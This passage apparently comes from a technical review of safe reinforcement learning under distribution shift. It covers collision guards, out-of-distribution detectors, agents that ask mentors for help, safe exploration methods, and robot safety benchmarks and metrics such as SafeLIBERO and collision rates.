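Pham and colleagues used the two better signals to build a guard that needs no training. It blocks a forward movement if the depth image shows that the movement would end with less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the same movement has already failed from the same place. The guard then turns the agent towards the nearest clear direction, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. Falling back on the policy's next choice, as the agent in the lava grid did, would rarely have worked, because at most 4% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy rated nearly as highly.

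In the stricter setting, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collisions, counted by movement, and raised the five tested agents' success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding allowed, success rates did not change significantly, but the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. The next table shows what each part of the guard contributed for one agent in the stricter setting.

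| Guard | Success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Movement history only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% |

Movement history freed stuck agents, which accounts for most of the extra successes, while depth prevented first collisions. The last row shows how much a better predictor of first collisions could still add. In this simulator, a collision means only that an obstacle shortened a movement, and there were no moving people. A rule that works only after the first collision may be acceptable for a slow indoor robot that brushes a wall, but not for a car.

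### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

The navigation guard works because its designers knew what kind of danger to look for. When designers do not know this, they often use *out-of-distribution detection*, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. This is a different task from predicting a collision, as the example of the car's road shows.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
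| Harmless | Clear road | Patch of paint on the road |
| Dangerous | Obstacle on the shoulder | Barricade on the road |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs distinguishes familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, but safety depends on whether the agent's action is dangerous. The failures in the lava grids belong in the bottom left cell, where the situation is familiar and the action is dangerous. Every training layout contained lava, and the new layouts came from the same distribution, so the agent could walk into lava without encountering anything unfamiliar.

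Tests of such detectors can fail to separate unfamiliarity from failure. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical settings such as gravity in simple control tasks and added noise to the images of a video game. They tested detectors only on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed, so they could not measure how often a detector would raise an alarm about a change that the agent could handle. They also describe earlier work on avoiding moving obstacles, in which an agent that used its uncertainty coped better with new obstacles, although its uncertainty did not rise significantly in new scenes.

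In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine. For five of the faults, they altered the recorded observations after the flight, so the fault did not affect how the lander flew. A detector could therefore score perfectly on these faults by raising alarms about flights that were no more dangerous than usual.

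No detector was best for every fault. The best on average predicts the lander's next state and measures the error. Its AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement within an ensemble. These figures come from comparing faulty flights with normal ones at the same point in time. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 in a comparison of scores before and after the fault, but only 0.539 with the fairer comparison, because it had mostly been detecting how late in the flight it was.

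A detector with a good AUROC could also be slow to raise an alarm. The one with the best average AUROC took 272 of a possible 334 steps, because its threshold was the highest score it had given to a set of normal flights. A lower threshold would make it faster but cause more false alarms. For a fault that made the lander move further at each step, a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps would also flag 17% of normal ones, or about 57 in 334. Mittag and colleagues used one game, one trained policy and 20 flights per fault, so the ranking of detectors may differ elsewhere.

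*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, by Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), suggests a better target for an agent's uncertainty, which should be high in new environments where the agent does not generalise, since no agent can generalise to all of them. An agent that copes well with a patch of paint would then not need to raise an alarm about it. The paper also warns that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates when inputs are extreme.

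### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

An alarm helps only if a safer action can follow it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right could ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent trained with coins in random places, and it chose one action each time the first agent asked.

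At first, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were uncertain, for example when even the most likely action had a low probability. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But it asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. An agent pursuing the wrong goal will usually still give one action a high probability when the next step towards that goal is obvious.

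Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It worked better than action probabilities, especially when applied to the agent's internal features, but no better than asking for help at random just as often. Random requests also clearly beat all five measures based on action probabilities. The researchers suspect random requests do well because they occur throughout the level, so the mentor can guide the agent before it makes a mistake.

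To find out how much room for improvement remained, they trained two controllers directly in the test levels to decide when to ask for help. This would not be possible in practice, but both controllers did far better than every other method. The one that received the game image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, typically near ledges.

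The researchers conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin, which is consistent with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the critic's estimates barely responded to it. If the features contain no information about the coin, an alarm that relies on them cannot detect that the coin has moved.

### The price of each request

Trinh and colleagues compared methods at the same frequency of requests and did not include a penalty for help in the reward. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), subtracts a penalty for every step under an expert's control. The penalty is α times the expert's average reward per step, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert would score 10 points in an episode and the agent alone would score 4. Handing over the whole episode scores 7 points if α is 0.3, but 2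 if α is 0.8. Asking only at the right moments could score higher than always or never asking.

The agent had no access to the expert during training, so the researchers chose its threshold for asking for help by simulating the test in the training layouts. They used a deliberately undertrained agent in place of the agent and the fully trained agent in place of the expert. This method requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will do in the new tasks. The researchers also excluded environments where they could not make the simulation similar enough to the real test.

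Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and robot manipulation tasks. No method was the best in more than three environments, and random requests again did surprisingly well. Confidence scores based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. Controllers trained with access to the test environment and the expert were substantially better than the practical methods in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that asking for help whenever a score crosses a threshold is too simple a rule. Their experts were programs, and each step of expert help carried a fixed penalty, whereas a human supervisor's time may be more valuable at some moments than at others.

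### When help comes with a guarantee

If some mistakes are permanent, an agent that learns only by trial and error has no guarantee of doing well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare the agent only with what is still possible from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since all its remaining actions are equally good.

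*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent that can ask a mentor for help is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section reveals nothing about the others.

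Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections, and the agent asks for advice 1,000 times in a million steps. It gets no advice on at least 9,000 of the sections. With two actions to choose from, it guesses in about 900,000 steps and is wrong in half of them. In the construction used for the proof, each wrong guess could have an average chance of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. Even then, the agent would have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps.

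The same paper gives an algorithm that works under two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and copying the mentor's action from an earlier input must not increase the risk by more than a constant times the distance between the two inputs. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever it has no nearby example of the mentor taking the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and the extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

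Under these conditions, familiarity is evidence of safety, because the agent copies what a safe mentor did in nearly the same situation. The conditions would fail if a cactus looked almost the same as a plant that needed water. The guarantee is also weak when inputs are complex. If ten numbers describe each input, the limit on requests for help grows in proportion to T^(41/42), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows about 720,000 requests in a million steps, compared with 100,000 if one number describes each input.

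The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents whose actions affect later situations. If the agent and the mentor start in the same state, the agent's total reward falls behind the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. So an agent can learn to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes would be permanent.

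In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that hands control to a mentor when it is pessimistic about even its best plan. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep earning them, but believes a novel plan might still lead to −L. The mentor takes over whenever the best available plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, where values are on the same scale as single rewards. If L is 100 and even the best plan has a 2% risk of earning −100 forever, its value is at most 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the mentor takes control.

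They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, and that its own plans never trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly. It also relies heavily on its mentors, who also take over at random times so that it can learn from them. These random takeovers become rarer only slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and still about a quarter of the time after a billion.

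### When nobody answers

All of these guarantees assume that a mentor is available whenever the agent asks. A robot without one needs a default behaviour. The blocking classifier in the lava grid ended the episode when it had blocked every action, but a car in traffic does not have that option. The navigation guard instead lets further movements through after three depth-based blocks in a row, so that the agent does not get trapped, even if the guard still predicts a collision from the depth image.

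Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. An agent that has to act alone needs a way to compare its remaining options as well as an alarm. The agent in the digit task made such a comparison when it named low digits because help was unavailable.

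## Exploring safely while rewards and dangers are unknown

An agent without a mentor could try to find out which of its reward hypotheses is right. A single collision on the road would reveal x to the car, but a collision is the harm the car should avoid. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) states that learning to be safe seems to require visiting unsafe states. Research on *safe exploration* aims to get the information with less harm.

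### What a single try is worth

Imagine a robot with two actions. The first earns 1 every time. The second also earns the same amount every time, but the robot doesn't know whether that amount is 3 or −3. Unlike the car, it sees its rewards, so one try would settle the question. With a discount factor of 0.9, its plans have these returns:

| Plan | Second action earns 3 | Second action earns −3 |
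|---|---|---|
| Never try the second action | 10 | 10 |
| Try it once, then keep to the better action | 30 | 6 |
| The same, but a bad result wrecks the robot | 30 | −3 |

An optimistic robot compares the best cases and tries the second action, because its reward could be 30 and the first action's is 10. A robot that plans for the worst case chooses the first action, because the second action's reward could be as low as 6. It could only change its belief about the second action by trying it, so it will still choose the first after a million steps, even if the second would have given three times the reward.

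A robot that maximises its expected return tries the second action if it thinks the good case has a probability above 17%. If it could not see its rewards, it would need a probability above 67%, because it could not switch back after a bad result. Permanent damage also raises the threshold, to 39% in the last row of the table and to 85% if the wreck carries a penalty of 100 instead of 3. The optimist tries the action regardless of these probabilities.

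Starting estimates alone can make an agent optimistic or pessimistic. Many agents choose the action with the highest estimated return and update only that action's estimate. Suppose a robot has two actions, and the first returns about 10. If both estimates start at 0 and the robot happens to take the first action, that estimate rises towards 10 and the robot never tries the other. If both start at 40, more than either action can return, trying one action lowers its estimate, so the robot then tries the other.

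Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that adding a constant b to every reward has the same effect, because it changes all true returns by b/(1 − γ) but leaves the starting estimates unchanged. Subtracting 4 from each reward therefore makes a starting estimate of 0 as optimistic as 40 was with the original rewards. In a maze with a reward only at the far corner, the agent learned faster when a constant was subtracted than when it received a bonus for visiting rarely visited places.

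Subtracting from the rewards is risky if a crash ends the episode. After the subtraction, the first action earns −3 per step, for a return of −30, while crashing immediately gives a return of −7, so the agent would learn to crash.

### Rewards that the agent can never see

An agent learns nothing from trying an action if the reward stays hidden, as it did for the plant-watering robot in half of its room. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest. The chest is worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe what it gets by going left.

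An optimistic agent would go left forever, because nothing it sees could lower the reward it expects. The researchers instead aim for the *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best one if every reward that can never be seen has the lowest possible value. An agent following this policy goes up to the gold, even if the chest is really there.

The agent does not know in advance which rewards it can never see and which are only hard to see. If it assumed the worst about every reward it had not yet seen, it might never look for them. The algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, it estimates rewards it has seen at least once optimistically, adding a bonus that shrinks with experience, and assumes the lowest possible value for the others. In "observe" episodes, it ignores the task and looks for rewards it has not yet seen.

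How long the agent keeps looking for a reward depends on an upper estimate of the chance that the reward will appear. After n tries without seeing it, the estimate is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets how persistent the agent is. With β = 3, the estimate is 95% after one try, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. In the practical version, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. If the logarithm is natural, the agent observes in about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 of the first million.

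Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal return at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that limit is proportional to 1/(ε³ρ), where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Halving ε multiplies the limit by eight, and lowering ρ from 1 to 0.05 multiplies it by twenty. The theorem does not limit how much harm the agent does in those steps, and exploration may well lead it to the snake.

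On 48 benchmarks, the algorithm did better than the previous best method on 43 and about equally well on five. In one grid world, it learned to avoid cells with hidden rewards, while the older method kept visiting them. Those cells had the lowest possible reward, so a pessimistic estimate was guaranteed to be correct. The researchers note that the older method would eventually reach the minimax-optimal policy if its estimates started out pessimistic. They scored both methods in separate tests without exploration, so the results don't measure harm done while learning.

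### Slowing down where predictions disagree

Some mistakes are harmless if the agent makes them gently. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this to let real robots learn from collisions at low speed. Their robot has an ensemble of networks that look at a camera image and a planned sequence of movements. Each network outputs a number y, which the function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns into a probability of collision. The planner uses a deliberately raised probability:

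L(mean of the outputs + λ × standard deviation of the outputs)

The planner multiplies its estimated probability of collision by the square of the speed to get the penalty for a possible collision. Suppose λ, the weight on disagreement between the networks, is 1 and their average output is −2, which on its own means a 12% chance of collision. If the networks nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the planner uses 13%. If the standard deviation is 2, it uses 50%, and the robot has to drive at about half the speed to keep the same predicted penalty.

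In simulation, a drone that ignored the disagreement had high-speed crashes during training, while one that accounted for it crashed at lower speeds. The researchers then replaced the disagreement with a constant to check whether any added caution would have worked as well. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one did so only by making the drone much worse at its task. The disagreement therefore carried information about where to slow down.

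A real model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it accounted for disagreement, and it drove about as fast as it did otherwise. In both cases, it finished almost 70% of its final runs without a collision. This is weak evidence because there were only two training runs per setting. A real drone that did the same crashed much less often but took longer to approach its target speed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have been too pessimistic, since overestimated uncertainty leaves a robot "perpetually scared".

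The designer specified the penalty for collisions, so these robots are uncertain only about which movements cause them. The method also requires some collisions to do little damage, which is not the case for a car driving among pedestrians.

### Practice in a sandbox before cautious adaptation

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) moves the most dangerous part of learning to settings where failure is harmless, such as a simulator. Its method, CARL, trains an ensemble to predict the next state in many versions of an environment. The ensemble isn't given the version as an input, so its predictions for a new version cover a range of possible outcomes. In the new environment, the agent plans cautiously and keeps training the ensemble on what it observes, which narrows the range.

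One version of CARL guards against low rewards by ignoring the best predicted outcomes when it plans. Its *caution parameter*, which runs from 0 to 100, sets the percentage ignored. At 0 the planner averages all outcomes. At 50, which the researchers chose by rule of thumb, it averages the worst half, as CVaR does. The other version subtracts a penalty for each predicted catastrophe and needs catastrophic states to be labelled during pretraining.

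In a driving test, a simulated car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Training used car widths from 0.05 to 0.1, and the methods then had to adapt to widths of up to 0.2. At the largest width, only the version with catastrophe labels managed the turn, by driving more slowly and swinging wider. The others hit the edge in nearly every episode. At the training widths, the labelled version's caution slightly reduced its reward.

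Caution about rewards alone was less reliable than using labels that mark which states to avoid. When a simulated running robot had a disabled joint, the version with only reward caution earned about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the same type of model without caution and about 1,400 for the version with catastrophe labels. In a task where a robot hand rotates two balls, the reward-caution version also dropped them more often than the model without caution.

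### Safety critics that overestimate danger

A *safety critic* is a network that predicts how much harm will follow an action. It learns from a separate cost signal, such as a penalty for each collision. The agent maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. *Learning to be Safe* first trains the critic in special environments, then uses it to restrict the agent while the agent learns new tasks. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic to overestimate danger. They prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration, whereas many guarantees cover only the final policy.

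Overestimating danger everywhere can leave the agent without guidance. Suppose two routes have true costs of 0 and 5, and a conservative critic predicts 8 and 9. Both routes now look dangerous, and the difference that should guide the agent's choice has shrunk from 5 to 1. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a simulated driving task, where a conservative critic raised its predictions across the whole map and blurred the edges of the real hazards.

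The critic is trained to overestimate cost mainly where it is uncertain. It measures uncertainty u by how much a small change to one training example would shift its weights. The pressure to overestimate is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. An example with u = 10 and above-average predicted cost therefore gets about 50 times as much pressure as one with u = 0.1 and low predicted cost. The method also creates artificial examples between uncertain cases and their nearest well-understood neighbours. This assumes that danger changes gradually between the two, so it could miss a narrow hazard.

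Bethell and colleagues report up to 40% fewer safety violations, with similar or higher rewards. The error in the direction and strength of the critic's guidance fell by about 83%. The critic still learns from costs that the agent incurs, so it reduces the harm of exploration but does not eliminate it.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A person can often tell that a situation is dangerous without anyone entering it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) use this in ReQueST, a method described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. ReQueST first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment works. It then generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour, asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward ensemble on the labels. The agent acts on these rewards only after the labelling is finished.

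ReQueST looks for sequences that make the ensemble members disagree and sequences unlike anything the person has labelled. It also looks for sequences with very high predicted rewards, which can expose false rewards before the agent pursues them, and sequences with very low predicted rewards, which provide examples of danger.

In a navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training and in the opposite corner afterwards, with a trap close to its new starting point. A program with access to the true reward provided the feedback. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

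The method succeeded here because it could get feedback on any position on the map, including ones the agent could not have reached in training. In a car racing game, realistic sequences worked better, since people would find it hard to judge nonsensical images. ReQueST also has to be able to depict the danger. In a test with handwritten digits, the agent had to handle digits missing from its training environment, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

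Learning how the environment works can be dangerous too. Reddy and colleagues had the agent behave randomly to learn this, and acknowledge that it may enter unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and point out that one model of the environment can be reused for many later tasks.

### Expert advice during training

An expert can also help the agent avoid danger while it learns. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested this at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The agent measures its uncertainty from both disagreement in its ensemble and the spread of possible returns, and requests advice when that uncertainty is high compared with recent values. It then follows the expert for several steps and must drive alone for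 several more before asking again.

The researchers tested the agents without the expert at three junctions they had not seen in training. The budget is the share of training during which advice was available.

| Advice in training | Success, dense traffic | Failure, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 33.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time, 50% budget | 67.3% | 32.7% | 52.7% |
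| Five steps at a time, 25% budget | 69.4% | 30.6% | 57.7% |
| Five steps at a time, 50% budget | 73.5% | 26.4% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time, 75% budget | 64.2% | 35.8% | 47.1% |

Advice helped when it lasted long enough to show a whole manoeuvre, but too much advice made the agent perform worse than it did with none. The best result in dense traffic is 6.5 percentage points above the baseline, only slightly more than the standard deviation of either figure. Failures include collisions, leaving the road and running out of time. Although the aim was safer exploration, the researchers did not report the number of collisions during training. They also did not compare their triggers with giving advice at random times, which worked surprisingly well in the mentor experiments of the previous section.

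*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such triggers. In a simulated motorway task, a teacher that saw all the traffic guided a student that saw only part of it, and the guidance became stronger when an ensemble disagreed. When each nearby vehicle had a 50% chance of being hidden at every step, the guidance fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. The ensemble predicted the student's next observation, and hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both its inputs and its targets, so its members could agree while missing half the traffic.

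A fixed schedule that gradually reduced the guidance earned an average return of 116.5, compared with 89.2 for guidance based on disagreement. Each average comes from three training runs. Haklidir suggested training the ensemble to predict the full traffic situation, which the teacher can see, but did not test this.

### Replaying the seconds before a collision

When collisions do no damage, an agent can deliberately seek them out during training. *SEA-Nav* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot in simulated rooms full of obstacles. Normally, a collision sends the robot back to its starting point, so it must cross the room again before retrying the difficult passage. SEA-Nav often restores the position and speed the robot had about two seconds before the collision. These restarts become more common as the robot gets better at reaching its goal.

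In the hardest simulated rooms, the robot collided in 5% of trials and reached the goal in 90% with this replay, compared with 8% and 83% without it. The collision figures correspond to 15 and 24 trials out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing other parts of the design increased collisions more. The collision rate was about 12% without a layer that corrects unsafe speed commands and 18% without a penalty for abrupt or excessive commands.

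The researchers then tested the robot in four real settings, with ten trials in each. It collided in one trial in ten in the three settings without moving obstacles, and in two in ten when a pedestrian crossed its path. The robot's built-in navigation, which first makes a map, had no collisions in the three static settings but moved at less than half the speed. It collided in four trials in ten when the pedestrian crossed.

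Training took about an hour on one graphics card, but the simulator ran 2,048 copies of the robot at once. Together the copies took about 197 million steps, or roughly 46 days of movement for a single robot. A real robot could not repeat its collisions on this scale, and nobody can return it to the exact moment before a collision.

### Which failures the results include

The methods differ in where the agent meets danger while it learns, and in which failures the researchers count.

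| Method | Where the agent meets danger while learning | Failures counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | In the real or simulated task, preferably at low speed | During and after training |
| CARL | In a sandbox, then in the new environment | During adaptation, but not in the sandbox |
| ReQueST | In random exploration before the questions | After deployment |
| Kazemipour and colleagues | In small simulated worlds | In tests without exploration |
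| Abouelazm and colleagues | In a driving simulator | After training |
| SEA-Nav | In a simulator, with deliberate repeats | After training |

SEA-Nav depends on a simulator where collisions do no harm, and CARL needs a similarly safe environment for pretraining. Leaving early failures out of the count is therefore reasonable for these methods, but it would be misleading for an agent that explores in the real world. If such an agent crashes 500 times in training and then once in every 1,000 trips, its later crashes will match those from training only after about 500,000 trips.

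A simulator also teaches an agent only the rewards that someone has written into it. SEA-Nav's robot learns how to avoid collisions, but its designers had already decided that collisions were bad. If a designer forgot to penalise collisions on the road, as in the earlier car simulator example, the car could not discover the mistake by practising in the simulator.

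## Benchmarks and measures: what a collision rate shows

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by a measure of exposure, such as minutes, metres or episodes. The choice of measure can change which of two agents looks safer.

| Robot | Distance | Collisions | Per minute | Per 1,000 metres | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 m | 0 | 0 | undefined | none |
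| Slow | 3,000 m | 6 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.5 m/s |
| Fast | 12,000 m | 12 | 0.12 | 1 | 2 m/s |

The fast robot has half as many collisions per metre as the slow one but twice as many per minute, because it moves four times as fast. The rate per metre matters more to someone who needs a fixed number of parcels delivered, while the rate per minute matters more to someone who shares a corridor with the robot all day. Collision speed matters to both, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. If the robots weigh the same, each of the fast robot's collisions has 16 times the energy.

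A rate per step ranks agents in the same order as a rate per minute if every step takes the same time. A rate per episode can rank either robot as safer, depending on how an episode is defined. If each episode lasts one minute, the fast robot has twice as many collisions per episode. If each episode is a 600-metre delivery, the slow robot takes 20 minutes and averages 1.2 collisions, while the fast one takes 5 minutes and averages 0.6. The rate also depends on whether a paper counts separate collisions, steps in contact or episodes with at least one collision.

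### Safe success, timeouts and the worst episodes

None of these rates penalises a robot for doing nothing. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) includes a baseline robot arm that never moves, so it never hits itself but also never reaches a target.

*Safe success* is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task without a collision. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, sorts the remaining episodes into successes with a collision, timeouts with a collision, and timeouts without one. In a *timeout*, the agent runs out of steps before finishing. Safe success can be low because the agent is reckless or because it is too cautious, and many timeouts without collisions can be a sign of excessive caution.

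Researchers can also apply CVaR to test episodes by averaging the returns of the worst ones. Suppose an agent earns 10 in 95 of 100 episodes and −50 in the other five. Its mean return is 7, but its CVaR over the worst 10% is −20. An agent that always earns 6 has a lower mean but a much higher CVaR.

This measure requires a reward function for the new layouts, and it misses any harm that function omits. If the function doesn't penalise collisions on the road, a car that hits every obstacle can still have a good CVaR.

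### Early benchmarks

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 collection of small test environments from DeepMind, includes a task called distributional shift. The agent learns to reach a goal by walking around lava, and the researchers then move the lava's edge by one row, keeping the goal and rewards the same. The lava already carries a penalty in training, so an agent that walks into it after the move has failed to apply a reward it was trained on.

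Procgen greatly increased the number of layouts, but its usual protocol draws training and test levels from the same generator. Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 suite of simulated robots, adds a separate cost signal for contact with hazards. It also rearranges the hazards between episodes, but its standard tasks use one generator throughout. Good results on either suite therefore show that an agent can handle unseen layouts, but not necessarily out-of-distribution ones.

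### Which part of the task changes

A shift can affect the starting state, the transitions, the rewards, the agent's observations or the way its policy runs. Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) on each of these five changes, in a grid with ten obstacles and one target. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one part of the task, and the agents kept learning for another 150. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

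| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Agent starts on another side | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Obstacles begin to move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Agent's view shifts by one cell | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Rewards change | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Policy's action scores are rounded | 87% | 82% | 81% |

DQN did much better with moving obstacles than with the shifted view, while PPO showed the opposite pattern. A claim that an agent is "robust to new layouts" therefore needs to specify the change. Several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

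PPO's success rate rose from 73% to 76% after its view shifted, but PPO was still improving when the shift came, and its overall success rate was higher in runs without a shift. The rise therefore doesn't show that the shift was harmless. Wibowo and colleagues recommend including runs without a shift in every test for comparison.

Most of these figures measure recovery, so they don't apply to an agent that stops learning after training. The paper also reports the immediate effect of each change, but its success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can lower it by at most two percentage points. When DQN started on another side, the immediate drop was exactly two points, which means that all five agents failed their first episode after the change.

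Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published tests in which agents did not learn after the shift. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA lost nothing in mildly different weather but lost about 96% of its return on new road layouts. Another method, DrQ, lost the smallest share on the new layouts, about 58%, partly because it had done poorly in training. Its return on them was 16, compared with 13 for a method that had lost 86%. A small drop on new layouts is therefore impressive only if the agent drove well on familiar ones.

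### Moving obstacles on a robot's table

*VLSA* (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The tasks come from an older benchmark, LIBERO, where the arm rarely hit anything, so SafeLIBERO adds obstacles. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and at Level II it stands further away but in the arm's path.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains policies only on Level I and tests them on both levels. The policies control the arm from camera images and a written instruction. The next table shows results for Level II, where the obstacles are in places not seen in training, averaged over 16 tasks with 50 episodes each.

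| Method | Episodes without a collision | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 70.6% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS, which corrects the starting policy's movements | 88.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA, further training with a limit on collisions | 75.9% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo, further training in a learned simulation | 73.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

AEGIS has the lowest collision rate and the lowest safe success. In one Level I task, it had no collisions in 50 episodes, but every episode reached the 500-step limit without completing the task. *DetAug* (2026) also reports that AEGIS and another method that intervenes while the robot is acting avoided most collisions but often timed out because the policy could not find a way around the obstacle.

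Counting steps in contact instead of episodes with a collision can also reverse a ranking. When the arm had to take a bowl from a cabinet at Level I, AEGIS collided in 34% of episodes and the starting policy in 76%. But AEGIS averaged 48 steps in contact per episode, and the starting policy 22. In the episodes with a collision, AEGIS therefore averaged about 140 steps in contact with the obstacle, and the starting policy about 29.

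The unseen placements were not harder on average, since the starting policy's safe success was 39.0% at Level I and 43.4% at Level II. SafeDojo's safe success fell from 53.3% to 49.6%, and its advantage over the starting policy shrank from 14.3 percentage points to 6.2. Much of what it gained from further training did not carry over to the unseen placements. Its lead over SafeVLA at Level II was one episode in 800.

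SafeLIBERO results are hard to compare across papers because researchers adapt the benchmark. *VLPSA* (2026) changes the success criteria slightly and uses a broader method of detecting collisions. *DetAug* gives its policy exact positions from the simulator and leaves out part of the benchmark where every method scored close to 0%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a third level with moving obstacles.

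High task success does not imply safety on other robot benchmarks either. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of the original LIBERO tasks, and each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of episodes. On a set of kitchen tasks, the policy with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine for safety.

### Making obstacles larger

An obstacle can also stay in place and change size. In Hao's experiment, a simulated arm reaches past two pillars that it cannot observe. The pillars have nearly the same positions in every episode, so the arm can learn a path around them. Hao penalised some agents only for contact, and others also for coming within 8 cm of a pillar or passing above it. Hao trained 30 agents of each kind with pillars of radius 3 cm.

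| Pillar radius | Safe success, contact penalty only | Safe success, extra penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 3.5 cm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 4 cm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 5.5 cm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

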